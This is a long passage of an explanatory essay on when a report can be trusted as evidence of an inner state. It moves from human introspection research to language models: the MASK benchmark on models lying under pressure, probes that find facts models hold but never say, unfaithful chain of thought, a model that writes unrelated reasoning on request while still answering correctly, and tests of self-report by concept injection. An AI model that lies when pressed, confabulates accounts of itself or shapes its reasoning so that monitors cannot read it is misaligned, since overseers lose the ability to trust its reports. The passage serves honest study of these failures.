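If the guard's belief is right 95% of the time and his report is faithful to his belief 90% of the time, his report is right 86% of the time (0.855 + 0.005). Swapping the two rates gives the same 86%. His belief carries about 0.71 bits of information about intruders in the first case and 0.53 in the second, while his report carries 0.42 in both. With a thousand more nights of reports, we could estimate the 86% more precisely, but we still could not tell which case we have.

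Asking the guard twice on the same night might help us estimate b, which is how often his report matches his belief. If he slips at random each time he speaks, two reports of one belief will agree on 82% of nights when b is 90%, and on about 90% of nights when b is 95%. But this works only if the slips are independent, and a guard who remembers his first answer will probably repeat it.

It fails completely with a guard who lies every time. His b is zero and his two reports always agree, yet they are as informative as honest ones to anyone who knows to reverse them. We could learn to do that by checking him on nights when we know the answer. A guard who tells the truth on those nights but lies on the night his cousin is the burglar is more dangerous, because the rule we learned would fail in the case that matters.

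### Making honesty pay

One response to insincerity is to pay people so that the truth is their best answer. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. If a forecaster states probability r for rain, her penalty is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't.

Suppose she privately thinks the probability of rain is p. The penalty she expects is

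p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her choice of r affects only the squared term, which is smallest when r = p. With p = 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. A scoring rule is called *proper* if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. The more obvious rule, in which the penalty is the unsquared distance between r and the outcome, is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better by exaggerating.

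The derivation assumes that she cares only about the expected penalty. A forecaster who dislikes risk will move her answer towards 50%, and one whose employer sells umbrellas may overstate the chance of rain despite the higher expected penalty. She must also understand the rule, her statement must not change the outcome, and someone must eventually find out whether it rained. The need to check the outcome rules out questions such as how much she enjoyed the rain. The incentive is also weak close to her true belief. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, saying 75% raises her expected penalty by only 0.0025.

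A proper rule has a side effect that matters here. The leftover term p(1 − p) shrinks as she becomes better informed, so the payment also rewards her for going to look at the sky. It would give even the off-duty meteorologist a reason to form a good estimate. We would then learn what she can find out, which may be very different from what she had in mind before we offered the money. (Offering bets and watching which ones she takes is a related method, but that is evidence from behaviour.)

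### Caution and sensitivity

A sincere person can still report too much or too little, because saying "yes" requires deciding how much evidence is enough. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists adopted in the 1950s, separates that decision from the quality of the evidence.

Imagine that each night leaves the greenhouse guard with some amount of evidence for an intruder, made up of footsteps, shadows and so on. The amount varies from night to night in a bell curve, and the curve for nights with an intruder sits higher than the one for nights without. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is his *sensitivity*, written d′. He reports an intruder whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, his *criterion*. If both curves have the same spread, we can calculate d′ from his hit rate H (how often he reports an intruder who is there) and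 his false-alarm rate F (how often he reports one who isn't):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Say the guard reports 84 of 100 intruders and raises 16 false alarms on 100 quiet nights, which gives him a d′ of about 2. His manager then threatens to dock his pay for false alarms. Over the next 200 nights, again half of them quiet, he reports only 50 intruders and raises 2 false alarms. He is now right on 74% of nights instead of 84%, but his d′ is still about 2, because z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2. He hears as well as before but is more reluctant to report an intruder. A colleague who also catches 84 intruders but raises 50 false alarms has a d′ of only about 1, so the hit rate alone would not distinguish him from the first guard before the threat.

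This calculation only partly separates the guard's sensitivity from his bias. If his criterion varies from night to night, his measured d′ will be lower than his true d′. The hits and false alarms would also have been the same if the threat had made everything sound quieter to him, by the same amount every night, instead of making him less willing to report. A change in "bias" may therefore be a change in willingness to report or in X itself.

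### Why did you pick that one?

Neither payment nor signal detection helps much if people lack access to the variable we ask about. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case that people often lack this access. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

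In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected word ("Tide" for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for another, the number who reported one was well over twice the number who had probably been influenced.

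Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, as an outsider would, rather than by remembering what happened in their heads. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague gave women the file of a job applicant and varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders, who were women who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

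Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation. A plausible guess is another bypass in the chain, because it comes from common knowledge and would have been the same whatever X had been.

It is a good standard, but the data behind it are limited. Each correlation compares group averages across only five details, so a figure such as 0.14 could easily have been quite different. Averages can also hide individuals who do understand their own minds. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that the shoppers may have denied the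 effect of position to avoid looking foolish, in which case their reports failed partly because they were insincere.

More recent work that measured individuals found people's reports more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, researchers estimated from each person's choices how much weight they gave each attribute of the options, and compared this with what the person said. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as chance would produce. Decision scientists the researchers consulted had expected people to know considerably less.

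Even accurate reports could be good guesses. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, which asks whether people could learn to introspect better, suggests training their attention in a way unrelated to the process they report on, such as with a meditation course. If their reports about that process then improved, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to a better theory of the process, because a meditation course doesn't teach one.

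The more important point for tracking is that most of these questions were about causes. A shopper who says "this pair is the best, because of the weave" is reporting an evaluation and adding a theory about what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. The shopper can be wrong about the weave and still correctly report that she prefers the right-hand pair.

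Some of the evidence they review casts doubt on even this concession. In one experiment, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up before electric shocks but never at pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were unrelated to their hearts, but they did not report being less afraid of snakes. Their fear may have diminished without their reports reflecting it, or it may have stayed the same while they became more willing to approach. We can't tell which from the experiment, because approaching a snake is no more a direct measure of fear than answering a questionnaire is.

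### Which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that what matters is what a person was attending to and when she is asked about it. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, the small store that holds what they are currently attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report the intermediate result 315 as she reaches it. She can't say how she recognised the numeral 7, because recognition leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. Other steps also stop appearing there as practice makes them automatic. If she is asked later, she must retrieve what she attended to from long-term memory, which is less reliable, and infer anything that was never stored there.

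Under their model, reports are therefore more reliable when people give them during a task or immediately afterwards, about particular events, and in answer to open questions. "Did you use a subgoal?" is a poor question because a person can answer "yes" without remembering anything. If she describes the subgoal without prompting, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers it.

By this standard, participants in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed could not have remembered what they were asked to report. Some were asked how they would have reacted to a story with a passage removed. Others were in effect asked why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met. Ericsson and Simon conclude that such findings are compatible with their model, but acknowledge that nobody had yet measured what the participants were attending to, so their conclusion is partly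 a prediction.

Card-sorting experiments, in which people stated a rule and then placed a card, give stronger evidence for using reports as stand-ins for an inner variable. In one experiment, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48.4% of trials. Guessing could explain this gap without any mismatch between what people said and what they did, because there were two piles and a guess would be right half the time. People who knew the answer on 43.6% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 71.8%, and 43.6% is close to the share of correct rules. When other researchers repeated the experiment, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on 11 of 34,408 trials.

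These reports are about simple, deliberate rules, which people should be able to report well according to the model. Even for these rules, a missing item in a spoken record is weak evidence that it was missing from the person's thinking, because people under heavy mental load stop talking.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Both sides expect people to be able to report their preferences, at least straight after choosing. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

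Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when their later comments were counted. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, which is a clear case of *confabulation*, a fluent account that isn't based on the state it describes. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, such as a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling, so some people's reports partly reflected their real preference.

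Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*, and it extends beyond photographs. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar trick with jam and tea, in which shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

Participants who don't report a swap may have noticed it and kept quiet, so their silence doesn't establish that they don't know what they prefer. Detection rates also vary a good deal with the circumstances. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that participants pointed out 18.9% of swaps at once but had identified 60.9% by the end. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones.

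In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice swaps they don't report by measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. In two computer experiments with 64 people in all, they swapped 8 of 30 choices and showed the wrong picture for five seconds before asking participants to explain their choice. Pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything. They conclude that people detect the swap but hesitate to mention it, out of politeness or because they assume they pressed the wrong key.

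This seriously challenges the original interpretation but doesn't quite settle the matter. Their participants had more swaps to notice, more time to notice them and no conjuror to mislead them, so some of the people Johansson and colleagues tested could have missed what these participants noticed. A wider pupil also shows only that something in the person registered the mismatch, not that the person knew about it. The 13% figure now looks like a poor estimate of how often people know what they chose, but it does show how little we can learn about that from an uncorrected report. The confabulated reasons are a problem on either account, because someone who noticed the swap and praised the wrong woman's earrings out of politeness has still given a false report that sounds like a true one.

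### Guessing right about what one can't see

Something in a person can register a fact that she never reports. *Blindsight* is a striking example. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and was blind in much of the left half of his visual field. He said he saw nothing there, but when they persuaded him to guess, he could point towards a light and tell a horizontal line from a vertical one far better than chance.

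So D.B.'s guesses were a good guide to what his brain had registered, even though his statement "I see nothing" was a bad one. Both are reports, so by the data-processing inequality, something in him carried at least as much information about the light as the better report, his guesses.

In terms of signal detection theory, D.B. might have had a faint experience and a strict criterion for calling it seeing, just as the guard whose pay was threatened kept quiet about faint footsteps. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight is degraded conscious vision of this kind. However, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested another patient, G.Y., in 1997 and found him more sensitive when he chose which of two intervals contained a pattern than when he said whether there was one. A strict but steady criterion would not produce that difference, though an unsteady one could contribute to it.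 The two sides disagree about what the patients experienced, but both accept that the information was there and guided the guesses.

Healthy people show a milder version of this. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people followed a voice in one ear while tones played in the other. Afterwards they said they had heard no tones, and in a signal detection test they couldn't tell the tones they had been played from new ones, but they liked the old ones better. Their preferences revealed information that the signal detection test missed, even though that test was designed to get around people's caution in reporting.

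### Belief, meaning and sincerity together

With all these methods, we assume we know what the speaker's words mean. Suppose a woman whose language nobody has translated walks into a cool room and says "mirrit". She may mean "it's cool" and believe it, or she may mean "it's warm" and be either mistaken or lying. We can't work out a speaker's belief, meaning and motive from a single remark.

In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed starting from the sentences a speaker holds true. An interpreter can often tell that the speaker accepts a sentence before knowing what it means. She accepts it because of what it means and what she believes, so if we knew one, we could work out the other. To settle what she believes, Davidson uses the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter chooses meanings that make the speaker mostly right, by the interpreter's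 own standards, about the things around them. He thought that unless we credit her with many true beliefs about rooms and weather, we have no grounds for saying that her mistakes are about rooms and weather.

In a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis set the larger task of working out what a man he calls Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis's version of charity allows for error, because it credits Karl with the beliefs that his evidence and upbringing should have given him. Karl's beliefs and desires must also make sense of his behaviour, and he must generally be trying to speak truthfully in his own language. The interpreter therefore has to infer whether Karl is sincere, using what he does as well as what he says.

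Suppose the woman says "mirrit" in 46 of 50 cool rooms and 3 of 50 warm ones. "It's cool" is the best translation, but it leaves seven errors to explain. If she turns out to have had a fever during five of them, the translation gains support. The interpreter can then learn something about the temperature of a room he hasn't entered by listening to her through the door.

If we follow charity and choose meanings that make her mostly right, then her being mostly right is little evidence that her words track anything. This resembles adjusting x until it fits X. To avoid the problem, we can fix the translation on one set of rooms and test it on others, since the choice of meaning doesn't guarantee that "mirrit" will keep predicting cool rooms.

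Others object that charity credits people with the wrong truths. The philosopher Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that we should prefer the interpretation that makes a speaker's errors understandable. If she calls a room hot after reading a thermometer that hangs in the sun, we should conclude that she made a mistake anyone would make, rather than look for an odd meaning of "hot" that makes her correct. Lewis's allowance for evidence leads to much the same conclusion.

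Several interpretations may also fit everything equally well. Davidson accepted some of this, and compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers describe the same facts. Lewis thought that if two seriously different interpretations ever satisfied all his constraints, this would prove only that we had not yet found all the constraints. This is more a statement of faith than an argument, and a critic can reject it.

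The hardest rival interpretation to exclude is that the woman means "it's warm" by "mirrit" and always lies. In every room, she would then say the same thing as an honest speaker who meant "it's cool". Lewis rules this out by requiring speakers to be truthful. That assumption is reasonable for people, since a community that always lied could hardly teach its language to children. The two interpretations are equally good for someone who only wants to know whether the room is cool, for the same reason that the consistently lying guard was as useful as an honest one. They make different predictions only about what she would say if she decided to tell the truth.

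## What language models say and write as evidence of what they hold true

A language model writes in a language we already know, so we don't have to translate "There are living woolly mammoths in San Diego Zoo" the way an interpreter has to translate "mirrit". But it is still unclear what the sentence is evidence of. The model may have learned something false about the zoo, in which case its internal variable X is wrong and the report R matches it. X may be right, and the model may write the opposite because of something in its instructions. Or the model may be writing a zookeeper's lines in a children's story in which the zoo does have mammoths.

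Language models write in character more often than people do, because they first learn to continue text in somebody's voice. A model playing a sea captain will write that it has spent thirty years at sea. To play him well, it needs some variable that represents what the captain believes. What it writes is good evidence of that variable, but not of what the model would rely on if someone asked it to plan a voyage.

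The *role-play objection* holds that a model never speaks for itself, because the helpful assistant that answers ordinary questions is also a character. This matters less for facts about the world than it may seem. If the assistant is a character who knows a lot and tells the truth, the model can play it well only by using the best information it has. The model's answers become a poor guide to what it holds true when the character is supposed to believe something else, or when we don't know which character is answering.

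### Asking twice

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate ignorance from dishonesty by asking models about the same thing in two settings. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a statement known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In the setting where nothing is at stake, they tell the model only that it is a helpful assistant and ask the question three times. For yes/no statements, they add two questions on related details. If the answers are consistent, the researchers count them as the model's belief, B. Otherwise, they count the model as having no belief.

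In a separate conversation, a human-written prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. The model may have to draft a press statement, continue a document that already contains the falsehood, or keep up a story that contradicts facts it received privately. A second language model records the value, S, that the answer commits to, if any, and a program compares S with B. The model has lied if S differs from B and was mistaken if B differs from the truth, and both can be true of the same answer.

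The table shows five of the models they tested. The "Evasive or no belief" column and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The last column excludes cases in which the model evaded the question or had no stable belief.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Belief correct | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |
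| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |

The main honesty score is the share of a model's answers that are not lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored highest of all the models tested, at 86.9%, because it rarely had a stable belief to contradict. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest by this score (−0.60). The negative correlation became weaker when Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no stable belief.

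They also gave most of the models each pressure prompt ten times. GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples. If every attempt had the same 44.5% chance of producing a lie, that figure would have been more than 99%. Whether it lies therefore depends much more on the situation than on luck, so it is sensible to ask what about those situations produces the lie.

### Which answer is the sincere one?

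MASK compares the answer a model gives under pressure with the answer it gives to a neutral prompt. The comparison is evidence of what the model holds true only if the neutral answer matches what the model holds true, and a critic can ask why we should believe that it does.

One reason is that the neutral answers are usually right. Whether or not a model is sincere, it could hardly get about 80% of these questions right without information about them, so by the data-processing inequality something inside it carries at least as much information as its neutral answers do. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation when such a model gives a wrong figure under pressure. The neutral answers are the better report, just as D.B.'s guesses were better than his statement that he saw nothing.

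But this argument works for the average question, and it is weakest for the questions where we would most like to know. Suppose training has taught a model to always repeat a company's false claim about the company's product. The model will give the same answer in both conversations, and MASK will record it as honest and mistaken. Repeating the question and adding related ones does not help if the model, like the guard who lied every time, never contradicts itself.

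The pressure prompt might also change X. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence, because a model could reasonably revise its beliefs in response to a phrase like "recent studies show". It is harder to rule out that a model told to act as a publicist draws on different information from the start.

The role-play objection applies most clearly to the examples in which the model writes on someone else's behalf. In Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on 500 unpublished examples, a third of the examples ask the model to continue a draft containing falsehoods or to produce disinformation, and about half of the disinformation prompts openly ask for a position that contradicts the model's beliefs. A ghostwriter who agrees to write a false press release may deserve blame, but the release is not evidence of what he believes. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead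 into the situations and did not check for it separately. However, they found that the lies were spread fairly evenly over all six kinds of prompt, including those in which the model misleads the user directly, which counts against the objection.

Adding a line that told the model to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for one small model and 8.8 for another. The models probably told some of their lies because they took lying to be part of the task. Whether a model is lying or acting matters to someone deciding whether to trust it, but it hardly matters here, because a statement made under pressure is a bad stand-in for X in both cases.

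Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to take it out of character, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. But about two thirds of those clear answers were lies, so a reply of "I lied" every time would have agreed in about 67% of cases. The follow-up is also another neutral question to the same assistant, so it relies on the assumption it was meant to test. Scoring errors are a further limitation. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

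Newer models score much higher. Scale Labs lists a top score of 96.28% and a score of 95.33% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on, compared with 72.27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Smarter Models Lie Less* points out that this score would also rise if models became more evasive or less consistent, but evasion probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Scale Labs reports that evasive answers and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25–35% of cases across models. If the leading models are within that range, they state their beliefs outright in at least 60% of cases, more than any model in the original study.

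However, the improvement is not general. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview that does not yet give figures, describes runs on seven newer models. Most still fitted the old pattern, with several on or below its trend line, but two were far more honest than the trend predicted. Some developers now train models directly for honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that such training reduced the model's rate of lying on MASK. After this training, a low rate could mean that the model has become more honest in general or only in situations that resemble the test.

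### Facts that never reach the answer

MASK treats the neutral answer as the most we can learn from a model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model holds but does not put into any answer. They cite earlier work that had hinted at such facts, including evidence from Orgad and colleagues (2024) that classifiers trained on a model's activations could improve its performance. But earlier work lacked a definition that would allow a fair comparison between what a model holds internally and what it expresses.

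Theirs is based on ranking. Take a question, such as who wrote a certain book, and a list of possible answers, some correct and some not. Any method of scoring the answers puts them in order, and its knowledge of that question is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs ranked the right way round) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Two correct phrasings and three wrong names make six pairs. If the wrong name scores higher in only one of them, K is 5/6. Random scores would give a K of about 1/2.

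One study tested three fairly small open models, whose activations anyone can record, on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, which are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They then scored the same answers from outside and inside the model. The outside scores used only the probabilities the model assigns to words: how likely it was to write the answer, that likelihood adjusted for length, and how likely it was to write "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The inside score came from a probe trained on a separate set of about 2,000 questions to predict correctness from activations.

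The inside score ranked answers better than every outside score in all three models, by a relative 40% on average (a rise in K from 0.60 to 0.84 would count as 40%). The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

It is unclear whether the model knew those answers or the probe worked them out. The probe could not simply have memorised them, because its training questions were about other facts, and as a linear decoder it has little capacity for reasoning. But it was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while the outside scores were fixed formulas. It may have learned to combine clues that the model computes but never combines itself, such as how familiar a name is and how well it suits the period. The probe would then be a milder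 version of Armstrong's superintelligence, which estimated the temperature better than the person did. The definition also requires the inside score to beat every possible outside score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three.

The result is therefore good evidence that the activations contain information about the correct answer, and weaker evidence that the model holds the answer in a form it uses. It is not evidence of insincerity, since nobody gave these models a reason to hide who wrote a book. It does suggest that a model may answer wrongly because it cannot put the information it has into words, as well as because it doesn't know the answer or isn't being candid. MASK would record such a failure as a mistaken belief. Testing whether X keeps its correct value while a model is lying would require combining the two designs and reading the activations during the pressured answer.

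### Reasoning as a written record

Many models now write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. If it records intermediate results as they arise, we should learn more from it than from the answer alone, just as we learn more from someone multiplying 17 by 45 aloud if they mention that 7 times 45 is 315. Researchers call the text *faithful* if it describes the computation that actually led to the answer.

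*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two studies from 2023 that gave early reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could reach an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still arrive at the correct answer, so in those cases the answer had not depended on the written reasoning.

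In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the first design, planting hints to the answer in the questions and counting how often the model's reasoning mentioned using them. Suppose a model chooses option C in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 runs with a hint pointing to C. About 10 of those 60 would have been C anyway, and we can't tell which, so when a single run doesn't mention the hint, we can't conclude that the hint changed the answer. But if only 15 of the 60 mention it, then in about 35 or more the hint changed the answer and the model left it out of its reasoning.

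This result parallels the nylon-stocking experiment, with the hint in place of the right-hand position. In both cases the report omits a cause, but that does not show that the rest of it is false. A model that took its answer from a hint may still write true things about chemistry before giving that answer, and those sentences can be good evidence of what it holds true about chemistry.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions even without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison with a similar result, though that comparison tested only hints that appeal to a model's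 tendency to agree with the user.

Nearly all of these tests compare one piece of a model's output with another. Parcalabescu and Frank pointed out in 2024 that such tests can be seen as measuring consistency rather than what goes on inside the model. MASK has the same limitation.

### A less informative record

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. The company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from a model's reasoning what it did and why. It differs slightly from faithfulness, because a reader may misunderstand a faithful text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the step from computation to text and the step from text to reader as needing separate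 evidence.

In the tests that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, a second model reads Astra's reasoning and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took through a mathematical problem, or whether it tried to cheat on a programming task. The score reflects both the cases the second model catches and the innocent ones it clears, so a model that flags every case scores badly.

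At most lengths of reasoning, Astra's text revealed less than Sol's, even though nothing in these tests encouraged Astra to hide anything. Most of the difference arose because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two. One of those two used health questions with an added cue. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave grounds that looked independent of the cue. Yet Astra mentioned the cue in its final answers to those questions more often than Sol did. This makes deliberate concealment an unlikely explanation, at least in that test, and is a reason to read the answer as well as the reasoning.

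Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules while they reasoned, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain relevant words. In passages of about a thousand *tokens* (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. Its written reasoning carried no information about the variable that produced the answer.

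### When the text is needed

The best argument for treating chain of thought as evidence is that models can't do some tasks without it. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of successive steps before it has to write something. In a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results into the text, where later steps can use them. Those results have to be reasonably accurate for the answer to be right.

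On this view, hint experiments test the written record where it is weakest, because copying an answer from a hint takes hardly any steps. Remembering an official's name also takes few. OpenAI's findings fit the defence fairly well. The gap between Astra and Sol mostly narrows in longer passages, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

One can test whether a task needs the text by removing or corrupting the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. If this trend continues, the defence will apply to fewer tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that the defence can fail even for tasks that do need the text.

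A model's need to write out its reasoning also gives us grounds to trust only the steps that its answer depends on. Suppose a model has to write a press statement that understates the poverty rate, and must first add up a long table of regional figures. It may need to write down the subtotals, which would show us what it took them to be. It does not need to write that it believes the published figure is false, or why it is giving that figure anyway.

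## Language models' reports about their own internal states

We could also ask a model what is going on inside it. Its report R is then about one of its own internal variables, X, and we want to know whether R tracks X.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method, in which you add the ones, carry the one and then add the tens.

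A reader could not tell from that conversation that the description is a confabulation. The school method does give 95, and a model trained on a lot of arithmetic can describe it fluently. The model would probably have written the same description if it had really carried the one, so the description is almost no evidence of which method it used. Further questions would not help, because the model could answer those from common knowledge too.

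An accurate description can be equally uninformative. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the usual design for language models) only because it learned the phrase in training.

### Putting a known state into the model

To check a report about X, we need to know X. The greenhouse guard's reports left open whether his beliefs or his honesty were at fault, because nobody could set his beliefs and see what he said. In a neural network, an experimenter can set part of the internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by *concept injection*, which works as follows:

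1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activation at one layer, just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that roughly represents "bread".
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
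4. From just before the question until the end of the answer, add v to the activation h at the chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength.
5. Run the same conversation with nothing added, and compare the answers.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified it correctly. Across 50 words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect an injected thought. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. Some model versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none.

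Lindsey sets four conditions for counting an answer as introspection:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct. The story about carrying the one fails here.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. The memorised phrase about being a transformer is accurate but not grounded.
- *Internality*: the state influences the description from within, and not through text the model has already written. A model with "bread" injected may notice after a few sentences that it keeps mentioning bread, but so would any reader.
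- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words. Suppose someone stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that has become the likeliest word. It need not have recognised anything about itself.

Injection tests grounding directly, because the experimenter changes the state and sees whether the report changes. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth condition, but the yes/no question provides indirect evidence for it, because an urge to write "bread" does not by itself lead the model to answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought.

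The injection did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it makes the model agree with anything. Another simpler explanation is that the model reports an injected thought because doing so lets it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey asked it to name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. It still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

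Even a successful answer may be partly invented. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

### A "no" that hides a "yes"

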